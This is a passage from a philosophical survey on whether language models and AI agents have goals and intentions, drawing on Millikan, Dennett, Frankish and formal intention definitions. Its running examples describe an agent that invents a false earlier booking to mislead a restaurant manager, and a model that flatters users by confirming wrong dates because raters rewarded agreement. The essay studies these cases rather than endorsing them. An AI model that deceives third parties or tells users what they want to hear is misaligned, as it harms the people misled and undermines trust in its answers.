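1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. It is the product of a device that has F as its own function, and that normally gets F done by making things like this.

A heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which kept animals alive to pass on the genes for hearts. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help spread the genes, so it isn't what a heart is for. Philosophers call such functions *etiological*, from the Greek for "cause". The second condition covers new things. The sentence about a lost booking that the agent sent to the manager may be new, but if the mechanism that produced it has the function of getting reluctant people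 to agree, the sentence has that function too.

This account deals well with failure. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Likewise, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole is after a mouse because crouching caught mice for its ancestors. Millikan regards feedback and persistence as signs of purpose, just as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acid. Larry Wright's formula concerns what behaviour tends to bring about, but Millikan uses "because" to refer to what actually happened in the past.

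Millikan also applies the account to intentions. On her view, a tenant's intention to write to her landlord has the function of getting the letter written. This explains how the tenant can intend to write for days before she starts, since a thing can have a function it has not yet performed. The account also suggests that the heart has no intentions because it lacks an inner state that represents the result it is there to produce.

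But the account has the strange consequence that if molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, its heart would have no function, and when it scratched an itch, the scratching would not be for anything. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's apparent purposes to fool's gold. She adds, correctly, that nothing so complicated has ever existed without the right kind of history. Still, if the double were thirsty and reached for a glass of water, it would be hard to deny that it was trying to drink.

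### A purpose that nobody wrote down

Fred Dretske gave learning the role that Millikan gives mainly to evolution. A thermostat's temperature sensor has the job of indicating temperature only because a designer gave it that job. By contrast, suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a tone is sounding. A certain brain state occurs whenever the rat hears the tone. As the rat learns, this state comes to cause pressing *because* it occurs with the tone, and so acquires the job of indicating the tone.

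Dretske thought that the same could happen in a machine. In a letter quoted in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he allowed that people could build an artefact whose states acquired a meaning of their own through learning, though not one whose states had it from the start. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between learning and using what was learned, and that nothing marks the point where an animal stops learning. This objection has less force when the account is applied to language models, because developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it.

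*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a different objection, that engineers could load a machine in advance with states that are bound to acquire the right properties later. Companies now routinely do something similar when they copy a trained network's weights onto a computer that has never trained anything. It would be odd if the original had purposes and the copy did not. Millikan's account avoids this result because it allows copies to have functions.

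To see how training could give a network a purpose that nobody wrote into it, consider a simple form of training by reward. The model writes a reply, a person or a program scores it, and a training program then changes each weight by

*η* × (*R* − *b*) × (slope of log P(reply) with respect to that weight).

Here *R* is the reply's score, *b* is the average score, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The slope shows how changing the weight would affect the probability of the reply. The change makes similar replies more likely if the reply scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

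Suppose users often mention a date they only half remember. Raters give an average of 0.9 to replies that agree with the user's date and 0.5 to replies that correct it. If the model agrees half the time, the average score is 0.7. Training then makes agreeing more common, because it scores 0.2 above the average, and correcting rarer, because it scores 0.2 below. The developers may have wanted accuracy, and may even have told the raters to reward it. But the formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy affects the weights only if it affects the scores. The model ends up agreeing with users because raters gave higher scores to replies that agreed.

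### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Natural selection and reward training both keep behaviour because of its effects. In natural selection, frogs differ from one another partly by chance, and those that catch more flies leave more offspring. Reward training instead usually adjusts a single network, and the training program calculates which way to move each weight. The network after a step is an altered version of the one before, not its offspring, so Millikan's first condition doesn't clearly apply.

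Biologists face a similar problem with traits that first appear during one animal's life and so have no evolutionary history of their own. Roloff discusses two solutions in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Justin Garson's theory drops the requirement that a trait must be a copy to have a function. Millikan's second condition keeps that requirement for the mechanism that produces a new trait, and lets the trait take its function from that mechanism.

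Reward training is closer to what happens to the rat, since one individual changes because of the effects of its behaviour. But the rat is hungry and eats the food, whereas the network doesn't receive its score in any comparable way. The training program uses the score to change the weights. The rat also eventually stops pressing if the lever stops working, but a released model with fixed weights will go on agreeing with new users' mistakes no matter how many earlier users complained.

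In this respect the model's habit is more like an instinct. Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This removes its competitors for food, though the chick surely doesn't know that. Dennett leaves open how far the reason for the behaviour is the chick's own. The same question arises about a trained network, and knowing why its habit exists does not answer it.

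The comparison is weakest for the first stage of a language model's training. A network that is learning to predict text does not send its guesses to anyone. If "1932" becomes more likely after a sentence about a bridge, that is because it came next in some text, not because it informed anyone. At most, this stage gives the network's states the function of predicting text.

*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* raises a broader doubt about applying biological ideas to artefacts. It argues that artefacts have no counterpart to fitness, and that we should look instead at how people reproduce and use them. For instance, a company may run millions of copies of a model because it is cheap, and we can infer little from that about what its replies are for.

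### Purposes that belong to people

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that we cannot understand what an AI system does without referring to the goals of the people who made it. Popa accepts that some systems have a minimal kind of agency, meaning that they are distinct from their surroundings and act there by themselves, according to some goal or norm. Such a system may also set sub-goals, but its overall goal belongs to the people who design it and approve its use.

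One of Popa's examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is unclear, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to get help. Its calculations alone do not explain why it overestimates the risk. We also need to know that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. In Popa's view, an animal is different because its goals of survival and reproduction do not come from anyone's design.

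Popa's main concern is responsibility. A toy robot might learn to entertain a child by racing around the flat, and then run into the child. It may be impossible to work out which of the robot's calculations went wrong, but we can still ask what its makers wanted it to do and whether they took safety into account. This is a good reason not to excuse the makers just because the robot learned the behaviour by itself.

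However, someone can be responsible for another person's behaviour without having the goal that it serves. If a father gives his son sweets whenever the boy screams, the father may be to blame for the screaming, but getting sweets is the son's goal. Similarly, a model that agrees with users' mistakes to win approval would not be pursuing a sub-goal of its designers' aim, because agreeing with mistakes makes the model less helpful.

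Dennett has a more ambitious argument against the idea that an artefact's purposes must always be its maker's. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you for some other mission. Dennett argues that if all the robot's purposes are only yours, then all our purposes are only those of our genes, since evolution built us to preserve our genes.

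Popa could reply that designers have goals and genes do not. Dennett himself stresses that evolution has no foresight. But if animals' goals are their own because no designer chose them, it is hard to see why a goal that training produced against the designers' wishes should belong to the designers.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives users a role as well. On its account, a system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it to predict text. A part of the system has a function if it contributes to what the system is for, whether or not anyone knows that it does. Roman builders, for example, knew nothing about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, but those minerals still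 had the function of strengthening it.

The proposal is meant to explain what a network's inner states represent, and it suits engineers who want to know why a chatbot is failing at its current job. It is less suited to explaining what a system intends. Dennett describes an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Its owner takes it to Panama and chooses it for use there because it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the meaning of people's thoughts could in principle change in the same way. But we would not ordinarily say that an employee had started trying to do something different because her firm found a new use for her work.

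### The tortoise on the beach

Some philosophers argue that language models lack the teleological structure of action, and so do not even speak. They imagine a tortoise crawling across a beach. By an incredible coincidence, its tracks spell out the answer to a problem that is tormenting a woman who walks by. The tortoise has not told her anything. It may have been heading somewhere, but it was not moving in order to help her. A language model is much more likely than a tortoise to give good advice, but according to this argument it isn't trying to help her either:

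1. To speak is to act, for example by informing or warning someone.
2. Anyone who acts has a goal of their own in doing so.
3. A language model has no goals of its own.
4. So a language model does not speak.

The third premise draws on Kant's distinction between organisms and mechanisms. Even a single cell maintains itself, and it stops being an organism if it stops doing so. A watch does not maintain itself, and it shows the time only because its maker wanted it to. The argument also includes a test case, a chatbot that gives terrible advice about hunting deer. We say that the chatbot has malfunctioned. On this view, it would make no sense to ask whether it was working perfectly and gave bad advice to protect the deer.

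One reply is that a model's advice is not a coincidence. Millikan notes that if a glacier happens to scratch the shape of the word "green" on a rock, the scratches are not a word. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses her ideas to distinguish a trained model from a duplicate that arose by accident. Only the trained model's replies are true or false, because its designers built it to produce true sentences. This shows that the model differs from the tortoise, but not that it has a goal of its own.

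Agents trained by reward on long tasks are a better counterexample. Suppose developers give an agent thousands of simulated bookings and score it only on whether it gets a table. Training strengthens steps that led to a table, such as asking about cancellations or offering to come later. When the agent is refused and asks about cancellations, it does so because asking has led to tables. It can also change its approach in response to the manager's replies. Nothing like this is true of the tortoise, which would have made the same tracks even if they had spelled out bad advice.

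It also makes sense to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate falsehood in such an agent. If the agent mentions an earlier booking because it misread an old email, it should stop mentioning the booking when someone corrects the email. If it invents the booking to get a table, correcting the email should make no difference, but it should stop inventing bookings when they no longer help it get a table.

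Defenders of the argument can still say that getting a table is not the agent's own goal. In one of their examples, a rude customer asks an AI assistant to order Chinese food. The assistant removes the customer's racial insults, translates the order and telephones the restaurant. They say the assistant intends nothing, partly because it is not hungry. But a human interpreter need not be hungry either, and she would certainly intend to order the food. They also accept that a soldier under orders is less responsible for what he does, but he still acts intentionally, even though someone else chose his goal.

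The interpreter and the soldier do have other goals of their own, such as earning money or staying out of prison. The best part of the Kantian argument is that nothing can matter to a thing that has nothing at stake, which resembles Sehon's requirement that a goal have value for the agent. Training on long tasks does not remove this objection, because nothing much happens to the agent if it fails to get a table. But the objection counts against the agent's intending anything only if intending requires something to matter to the agent, and a teleologist who explains intention by guidance need not accept that.

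### One wrong date and three purposes

Suppose someone asks the model that learned to agree with users when a bridge opened. She says she thinks it was 1934, and the model tells her she is right, although the bridge opened in 1932. The designers wanted helpful answers, training rewarded answers that won approval, and the user wanted the correct year. Which of these was the system aiming at?

If we go by deployment functions, the reply is a malfunction, because the designers and the user both wanted the true date. But someone else may use the same model to write flattering letters to her boss, and then it also has the function of flattering. A system can have as many deployment functions as people have uses for it. The definition doesn't determine which of them, if any, explains a particular reply.

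Etiological theories of function give two answers about what a model's habit of agreeing is for. On a theory like Garson's, the habit seems to be for winning approval, because approval strengthened it. But on Millikan's second condition, the training procedure is itself a device that developers use to produce helpful models. The model therefore has the function of being helpful, and one that agrees with mistakes is defective, like a can opener that doesn't open cans. Dennett thinks that when two interpretations of a function are both well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct.

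Millikan (2021) calls it "quite pointless" to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and would rather ask what each notion is useful for. That approach seems right here. The user needs to know that the reply is a failure, and she can judge this from the system's function in deployment. A developer who wants to correct the model needs to know that training rewarded approval, because the developer can then predict that the model will also get other questions wrong when the user suggests an answer.

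Approval is also the best candidate for the system's own aim, because it explains why the model repeats the user's date. But the training history does not prove that the model is aiming at approval now. An experimenter could test this by having the user say that she has bet a friend it *wasn't* 1934 and hopes to win. A model that aims to please her should say that it wasn't. If the model still agrees with whatever date she mentions, it is probably following a habit that approval produced, much as the cuckoo chick follows its instinct.

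### The network, the conversation and the character

It is also unclear whether the aim would belong to the network or to a single conversation. Training changes the network's weights, which suggests that a purpose that comes from training belongs to the network. But one network can run many conversations at once. While one agent invents a booking to get a table, another agent with the same weights may be helping the restaurant's manager detect invented bookings. If both aims belonged to the network, it would be trying both to deceive the manager and to prevent the deception. It is more natural to say that training gave the network certain tendencies, and that each conversation has its own aim.

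A third possibility is that the aim belongs to a character. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), the proposal is that a language model can continue a text as many different characters, and that the choice narrows as the conversation goes on. Developers train and instruct the model so that it usually plays a helpful assistant. We can then say what the assistant wants, just as we can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without thinking that the actor made the same mistake.

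Shanahan and colleagues apply this to a chatbot whose instructions make it sell cars for more than they are worth. The character it plays intends to deceive buyers, but the model does not. A human actor has goals besides those of his character, such as pleasing the audience, but according to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model has no such goals, and its behaviour is "role play all the way down". In later work, Shanahan has allowed that some of these systems may be best interpreted in intentional terms.

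Berger and Dung object that "role play" covers several theories. In one, the model only predicts text. In another, which Marks and colleagues developed in 2026, the network represents a character's mental states and may or may not have its own. In others, a model plays a role in some situations and acts on its own goals in the rest. One can say that a model is playing a liar when it lies and an honest person when it tells the truth, so almost any behaviour will fit the idea unless defenders specify which characters a model plays and when.

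Their other main objection uses David Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and *realising* one, which means really having the character's beliefs and desires. If a system never drops a character and always does what someone with those beliefs and desires would do, it is hard to say how it is only pretending. Someone could still point to a difference in its internal workings, but Berger and Dung think defenders of role play have to show what the difference is.

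This objection seems particularly strong for agents. An agent playing an assistant can get a real restaurant table by misleading a real manager, which a fictional character such as Hamlet cannot do. If the assistant's goal determines what the agent sends, how it responds to refusals and when it stops, then the goal is guiding behaviour outside any fiction. On an account that explains intention by directed effort, there is then little reason to attribute the goal only to the character. The best candidate for having the goal is the particular run of the model in which the character persists.

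Berger and Dung suggest testing whether a model's behaviour depends more on incentives or on cues about its character. In the restaurant case, an experimenter could vary how hard it is to get a table without lying, and separately describe the agent in its instructions as scrupulous or ruthless. If the difficulty affects how often the agent lies much more than the description does, this is some evidence that the agent has a goal of its own. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the model might play a ruthless character without being told to, and such a character would also lie more when lying helped.

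Evidence from inside models is also mixed. Berger and Dung describe a probe that seems to track how much a model likes a task. When the model plays its usual assistant character, the probe responds strongly to mathematics and weakly to writing a phishing email, but when the model plays an evil character, it responds strongly to phishing. If the probe is tracking a desire, the desire changes with the character. In another study, models kept to the assistant character while helping with code and writing, but tended to drift from it in conversations about philosophy or emotions. An agent that books restaurants may therefore keep one character and one aim for the whole task, even if the same network would drop both in a different kind of conversation.

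## Goals attributed by interpretation and by formal test

An observer can test whether an agent keeps the same aim throughout a task by assuming that it does, predicting its next action, and checking the prediction. Some philosophers think that there is nothing more to having an aim than being predictable in this way. According to *interpretationism*, a system has whatever beliefs, desires and intentions best explain and predict its behaviour.

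### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and a chess computer illustrates all of them. From the *physical stance*, you would trace the electricity through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, you assume it works as designed, so you expect pressing "new game" to clear the board. From the *intentional stance*, the only one that is much help in playing against the computer, you treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If you leave your queen undefended, you expect the computer to take it, because it wants to win and knows where the queen is.

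Dennett holds that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has them. It need not contain a separate symbol for each one. One can say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though no line of its code expresses that thought.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) sets out two conditions that Dennett places on the intentional stance. We should take the stance only if it lets us predict things that we couldn't feasibly predict from the other stances, and we shouldn't attribute beliefs and desires more specific than our predictions need. The first condition excludes a boulder rolling downhill, because anyone who knows about gravity can predict where it will go without supposing that it wants to reach the valley.

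The rule "heating on below 20 degrees, off above" predicts everything a thermostat does, so the first condition seems to exclude it too. Dennett nevertheless thinks it can be useful to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, and he uses the second condition to limit the beliefs he attributes to it. Because a thermostat can't tell a room from a fish tank, it believes only that "the something is too something", in Frankish's paraphrase, and not that the room is too cold. Dennett also imagines improving the thermostat step by step, such as by letting it see whether people are shivering and order its own fuel. We would gradually need to credit it with beliefs about people and fuel, but there would be no obvious step at which it first had real beliefs.

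Still, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the basic thermostat believes anything. If we apply the first condition strictly, the basic thermostat wants nothing, while the improved one may want a warm room, which is a more sensible result. But the strict version also seems to imply that people would stop having beliefs if a scientist could predict their behaviour from their brain cells alone. Dennett answers that such a scientist would miss a real pattern. She might predict every movement of a woman hailing a taxi to the station without noticing that the woman could also get there by phoning for a taxi or running for a bus. The basic thermostat's behaviour has no such pattern, because it has only one way to warm a room.

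### From answers to intentions

If interpretationism is right, language models have a fairly good claim to intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the opposing view that a model is like a photocopier, whose copies mean something only because people wrote the originals. This view has difficulty explaining how a model can use a new name. Suppose a user asks for help with three unnamed kittens, and the model writes that it will call the ginger one Biscuit and that Biscuit needs a separate bowl. "Biscuit" seems to refer to the user's kitten, though nobody in the training text used the word for that animal. The reference is easy to explain if the model intends to use the name for the kitten, and an interpretationist can say that it does without claiming that it is conscious.

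Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the other direction. They hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning. Each argument relies on a connection between meaning and intention, so choosing between them depends on whether we are more confident that "Biscuit" refers to the kitten or that the model intends nothing. But both claims could be true, because the owner's intention could make the name refer to her kitten, as it would if she had taken the name from a random name generator.

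Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether models have inner representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, rather than relying only on good explanations of text. They argue that models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation, but find the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. Such dispositions matter for attributing goals because, on the interpretationist account they consider, a system's desires are roughly the goals that its actions promote. If a model's choices change whenever someone rewords the question, there may be no goal that those choices consistently promote.

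Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach the boldest conclusion, that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They start from something most users would accept, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then follow a series of links:

- anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions;
- anything that acts has intentions that set the goals of its actions;
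- anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.

Similar links lead from answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief. Cappelen and Dever treat this behaviour as evidence of intentions, much as finding Jones with a knife beside a corpse is evidence that he is the murderer. They do not say that having intentions *consists in* behaving this way, so they are not interpretationists in the strict sense. A critic therefore cannot object merely by imagining a mindless machine that gives the same answers, but has to give some reason to think that ChatGPT is such a machine.

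A critic might object that ChatGPT only seems to answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can tell what has a mind, with an accuracy they would put well above 99%. Hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs, and even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. But people achieved this accuracy in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we detect minds only by recognising people, and point out that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that we are willing to attribute minds to such creatures, but not that we do so accurately, because a fictional creature has a mind whenever its author says so.

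Even if the whole argument works, it shows only that a chat model intends to answer, not whether the model is trying to inform the user or please her.

### The chat game

Frankish deliberately takes the approach most favourable to language models, and still finds that they have only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named the town of Berdychiv. It also told him that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where her favourite author had married should go to Berdychiv. These replies are easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes Balzac married in Berdychiv, and very hard to predict otherwise. Frankish therefore accepts that models have an enormous number of beliefs.

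Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need one another's help, so it makes sense that they want to inform and warn each other. A language model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. Frankish concludes that it wants only to play what he calls the *chat game*, in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chess computer likewise wants only to play chess. Models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want almost nothing.

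One could also try to interpret people's conversation as a chat game. Frankish answers that what people say fits in with the other things they do, which the chat game does not predict. This is a good answer, but it suggests that his conclusion about chatbots does not extend to agents, because a restaurant-booking agent's messages fit in with its searches, calendar entries and payments. The chat game also predicts the wrong message when the agent invents an earlier booking, since a truthful player would not do that. The goal of getting a table predicts the invention quite well.

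Frankish could say that the agent's instructions set up a different game, which it wins by getting a table. But someone who bluffs at poker because she loves poker still intends to mislead the other players. He could instead insist that a system without needs cannot want a table, but he is willing to say that a chess computer, which has no needs either, wants to play chess.

### Can the appearance of goals be explained away?

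In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common strategies for debunking talk of machine minds and find neither decisive. Sceptics point either to a model's mistakes or to its training.

A mistake may not reflect on the ability being tested. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, forgetting that it was Noah. Whether a failure is evidence against having a goal depends on the kind of failure. An agent that tries to get a table and fails may still have wanted one, but this is much less likely if it stops trying as soon as someone slightly rewords its instructions.

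According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an explanation from training or mechanism debunks a mental explanation only if it competes with the mental one and is better. "It is only multiplying matrices" does not obviously compete, because we can explain a person's behaviour both by her neurons and by her reasons. They accept that some explanations do compete. For example, human writing is full of reports of conscious experience, so training on it plausibly explains why a model produces such reports, whether or not it has any experiences.

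It seems possible to explain why a chatbot writes "I really want to help you" without attributing a goal to it. This is harder with an agent that cannot get a restaurant table at eight, asks about nine, and then asks about cancellations. Reward training may explain this persistence, but it does so by giving the agent a tendency to do whatever gets a table, which is close to what an interpretationist means by a goal.

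Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way, but that we should be more careful about attributing consciousness. Intention belongs with the undemanding states if intending is directing behaviour at an end, but probably not if, as Anscombe thought, it requires a special kind of knowledge of what one is doing.

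In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. He attributes them to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, which fits the idea that an aim belongs to one run of a model. The prefix helps researchers discuss what a model will do next, but it is less useful for deciding whether an agent lied, because it leaves open whether a quasi-intention to mislead is enough for lying.

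### Intention as the reason for a choice

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, replace the interpreter's judgement with a mathematical definition of intention-with-which. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be "just as good for the agent" were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

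The definition uses a *structural causal influence model*, which combines a diagram of causes and effects with equations for how each variable depends on others. One variable is the agent's decision, and another is its utility, a number for how good the result is from the agent's point of view. To guarantee an outcome, one sets the variable for that outcome directly, which changes its effects but not its causes.

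Suppose the restaurant agent can either invent an earlier booking or join the waiting list. If it invents a booking, the manager believes that he lost one and finds a table, and another party goes without. Joining the waiting list has none of these effects. Getting a table is worth 10 to the agent, and inventing a booking costs it 1 because of the extra risk. Its utility is then as follows:

| Outcome guaranteed for either choice | Invent a booking | Join the waiting list |
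|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| The user gets a table | 9 | 10 |
| The manager believes he lost a booking | 9 | 10 |
| Another party goes without | 9 | 0 |

The agent intends to get the table, because if one were guaranteed, the waiting list would be the better choice. It also intends the manager to believe falsely that he lost the user's booking, because if a colleague had already convinced him of this, he would make room for her without the agent's story. The agent foresees another party's disappointment but does not intend it, because turning that party away does not produce a table for the user. In this model, the disappointment is an effect of her getting one.

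More generally, let π be what the agent does and π′ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if, for some alternative π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π,

and nothing smaller than *Y* would be enough. The last requirement keeps out irrelevant outcomes and allows for several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity because it helps people, makes her look good and reduces her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so that donating gives her 12 − 5 = 7. With one benefit guaranteed, keeping her money is worth only 4, but with two guaranteed it is worth 8. So any two benefits are enough, and no single one is. Since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but adding it to a set makes no difference, so she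 doesn't intend to get it.

The definition requires the agent's utility and its own picture of the situation, which researchers cannot observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and switches to another action only when it gains by doing so.

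Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4's intentions by checking whether its response changed when an outcome was already guaranteed. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended him to get help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. An experimenter can guarantee an outcome to a chatbot only by adding words to its prompt, and those words may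 also affect its response in other ways.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The behavioural version draws on *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2023), which proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose an electrician rewires a house so that the thermostat's switch turns on a cooler. The thermostat still closes the switch when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. A person operating the switch would stop after discovering this. The thermostat alone therefore fails the test, but a manufacturer that knew about such houses would build thermostats that close the switch when the room is warm. An observer who includes the manufacturer in the system will therefore find an agent.

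A language model that has learned to agree with users' mistakes raises the same problem. The released model does not adapt, but its training would have produced different behavior if raters had preferred corrections.

What counts as adapting also matters. Under Kenton's test, a system adapts if the rule connecting its observations to its actions changes. In their demonstrations, Ward and colleagues count any reply with a different meaning as a change in the rule. By that looser standard, even the thermostat intends a warm room, since it turns the heating off if someone warms the room with a fire. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

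Matt MacDermott and others treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a single choice between *n* options, the score in bits is the highest value that any β gives to

average of [log₂ P(choice) − log₂(1/*n*)],

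where P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of that choice). When β is 0, the formula predicts random choices, and as β grows, it predicts the best option more and more confidently.

For example, a mouse might see cheese on the left or the right, equally often, and go to it 90% of the time. If cheese is worth 1, the best value of β is about 2.2, which predicts that 90% rate, and the mouse scores about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that always turned left would score 0 because it would find the cheese only half the time.

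The formal test resembles Dennett's approach but sets a much lower standard. It compares the goal-based description only with random choice, while Dennett wants the intentional stance to do better than any feasible simpler description. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always turned left would score the full 1 bit for pursuing cheese, even if turning left were only a habit. An experimenter therefore has to vary the situation before a high score is good evidence of a goal.

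When nobody knows the system's utility, an observer can search for the utility that best predicts its choices. The observer has to limit which utilities are allowed, because one that rewards turning left would make a mouse that turns left out of habit look perfectly goal-directed, no matter where the cheese was. The same problem arises in Sehon's example of a rock whose only desire is to obey the laws of physics.

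### Choosing the model, and what the definition leaves out

Formal tests still require judgement, because someone has to decide what goes into the model. If the diagram of the restaurant leaves out the manager's belief, no calculation will show that the agent intended to mislead him. Someone also has to choose the alternatives. Suppose a woman can walk home by either of two equally good roads, and the model includes no other options. The other road is just as good even without a guarantee that she gets home, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get home. Adding the option of staying at the office corrects this.

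The model also has to match the agent's own view of the situation. Ward and colleagues use a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he thought the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people. A researcher who drew the diagram with one man in it could easily conclude that he did.

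Kenton's test and MacDermott's measure can show at most that a system has a goal. The definition from Ward and colleagues captures much more of intention, since it distinguishes means from side effects and depends on what the agent believes. They also argue that it captures commitment, because the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. Choosing a policy is weaker than commitment in Bratman's sense, since even a chess program that searches again before every move would satisfy the definition.

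In Bratman's video game example, a player aims at a target in each of two linked games and wins a prize for hitting exactly one. Because luck is involved, Ward and colleagues would apply their definition of intention separately to each way the games might turn out. Playing neither game would be just as good as playing both only if she were guaranteed a hit on target 1 whenever she would have hit only that target, and likewise for target 2. So when she wins by hitting target 1, the definition implies that she intended to hit it, and the same goes for target 2. McCann would welcome this result, but Bratman would say that the definition has identified only what she was trying to do.

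## Experiments on goals and plans in language models

Whether an agent intended to mislead someone depends partly on how the agent represented the situation. Researchers study this by varying a model's task and watching what it does, and by looking inside the model for representations of its goal and the steps towards it.

### Finding a way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid, with every wall shown, and asked it to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. A run failed if the model took more than one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

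In one set of runs, the model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in full mazes. This decline is consistent with the model having a goal, since a person who badly wants to get out of a maze also takes more wrong turns in a harder one.

A better test was to change the grids without making them harder. The researchers rotated, reflected and transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's results. A model that only had a habit of moving right and down should have done worse on the rotated grids. This model reached the goal from different positions and by different routes, so its behaviour was plastic in the sense that Nagel and others had in mind.

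The researchers then added keys. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

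The route with the key was not a detour, so choosing it only shows a preference. Making a detour for a key when the map shows no door is harder to explain as a means to the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. On the role-play view, it may have been continuing the story of a game in which players pick up keys. An experimenter could apply Anscombe's test by adding to the instructions that the key opens nothing. If the model still made the detour, it would not be doing so to reach the goal square.

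These results help explain why Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. They found some support for such dispositions in game-theoretic settings, where the best choice depends on what other players do. GPT-OSS-20B's disposition to head for the goal was stable when the grid was rotated, but less stable when the grid contained a key.

### A blurred map

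To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on its activations from just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, a probe had to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better kind of probe was about 70% accurate. It correctly labelled the true goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

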